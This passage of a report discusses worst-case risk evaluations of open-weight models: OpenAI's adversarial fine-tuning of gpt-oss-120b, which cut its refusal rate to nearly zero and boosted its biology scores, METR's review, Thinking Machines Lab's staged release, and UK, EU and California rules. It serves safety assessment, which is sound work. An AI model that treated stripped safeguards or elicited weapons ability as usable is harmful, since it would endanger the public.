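*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published attempt to measure something like this. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They simulated an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and gave the model tools such as a web browser.

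Training easily cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. In biology, the fine-tuned model improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. Wallace and colleagues compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in published procedures. On a new test built from unpublished procedures, it was clearly better than all three, but so was gpt-oss before the harmful fine-tuning. In tests by SecureBio, an outside group, the fine-tuned model beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by about 3 to 5 points.

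Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that specialised training did not fix.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to attackers' biological abilities but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model.

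Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, so they searched for the first maximum in the formula but not the second. This makes the rivals look weaker and the added risk look larger. But their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did, which would make the added risk larger than they measured.

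Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If a rule lets each new open model score up to two points above the best existing one on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases could raise the best available score by 20 points without breaking the rule. A fixed limit prevents this, so they recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expect that if small open models eventually reach the High level, releasing them safely will need new methods, such as task blocking and TAR.

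METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the study's methods while OpenAI was still working on it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for the High level in advance, but did not reveal them, so outsiders cannot check how close the fine-tuned model came. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that might retrain the model heavily for its own research and then publish the new weights.

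Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, assessed Inkling in a comparable way. It suppressed the model's refusals, ran a fine-tuning study to find its worst-case abilities, and had four outside organisations test it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But it calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", since a model no more capable than its rivals may still make a harmful ability easier to use. The company therefore also considered how easily people could customise Inkling and whether its handling of images and sound added to the danger.

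Thinking Machines Lab prefers to widen access to its models in stages. In one stage, users can fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor them and cut off their access. It followed this plan with Inkling 2 Small in November 2026. Customers could fine-tune the model immediately, but the company held back the full weights until outside safety testing was complete (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

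### What governments ask for

Guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports tests of this kind. The institute says that testing a model's answers alone cannot reveal the risks of modifying the model. It recommends giving auditors full access and measuring worst-case abilities under adversarial fine-tuning.

Zhang concludes that, on weapons and cyberattacks, governments have mostly enforced transparency rather than prescribed particular technical measures. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties of documentation and transparency. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, but according to TechCentral.ie the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks. For those, the European Commission can demand an assessment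 before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The Centre for Future Generations objects that developers still decide for themselves whether to release weights, without a shared standard. A standard would have to specify which attacker the test should represent, since a state laboratory and one person with a laptop have different easiest alternatives. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. To compare marginal risk, they would also need to agree on which rival models to include, and to fine-tune each one as thoroughly as their own.
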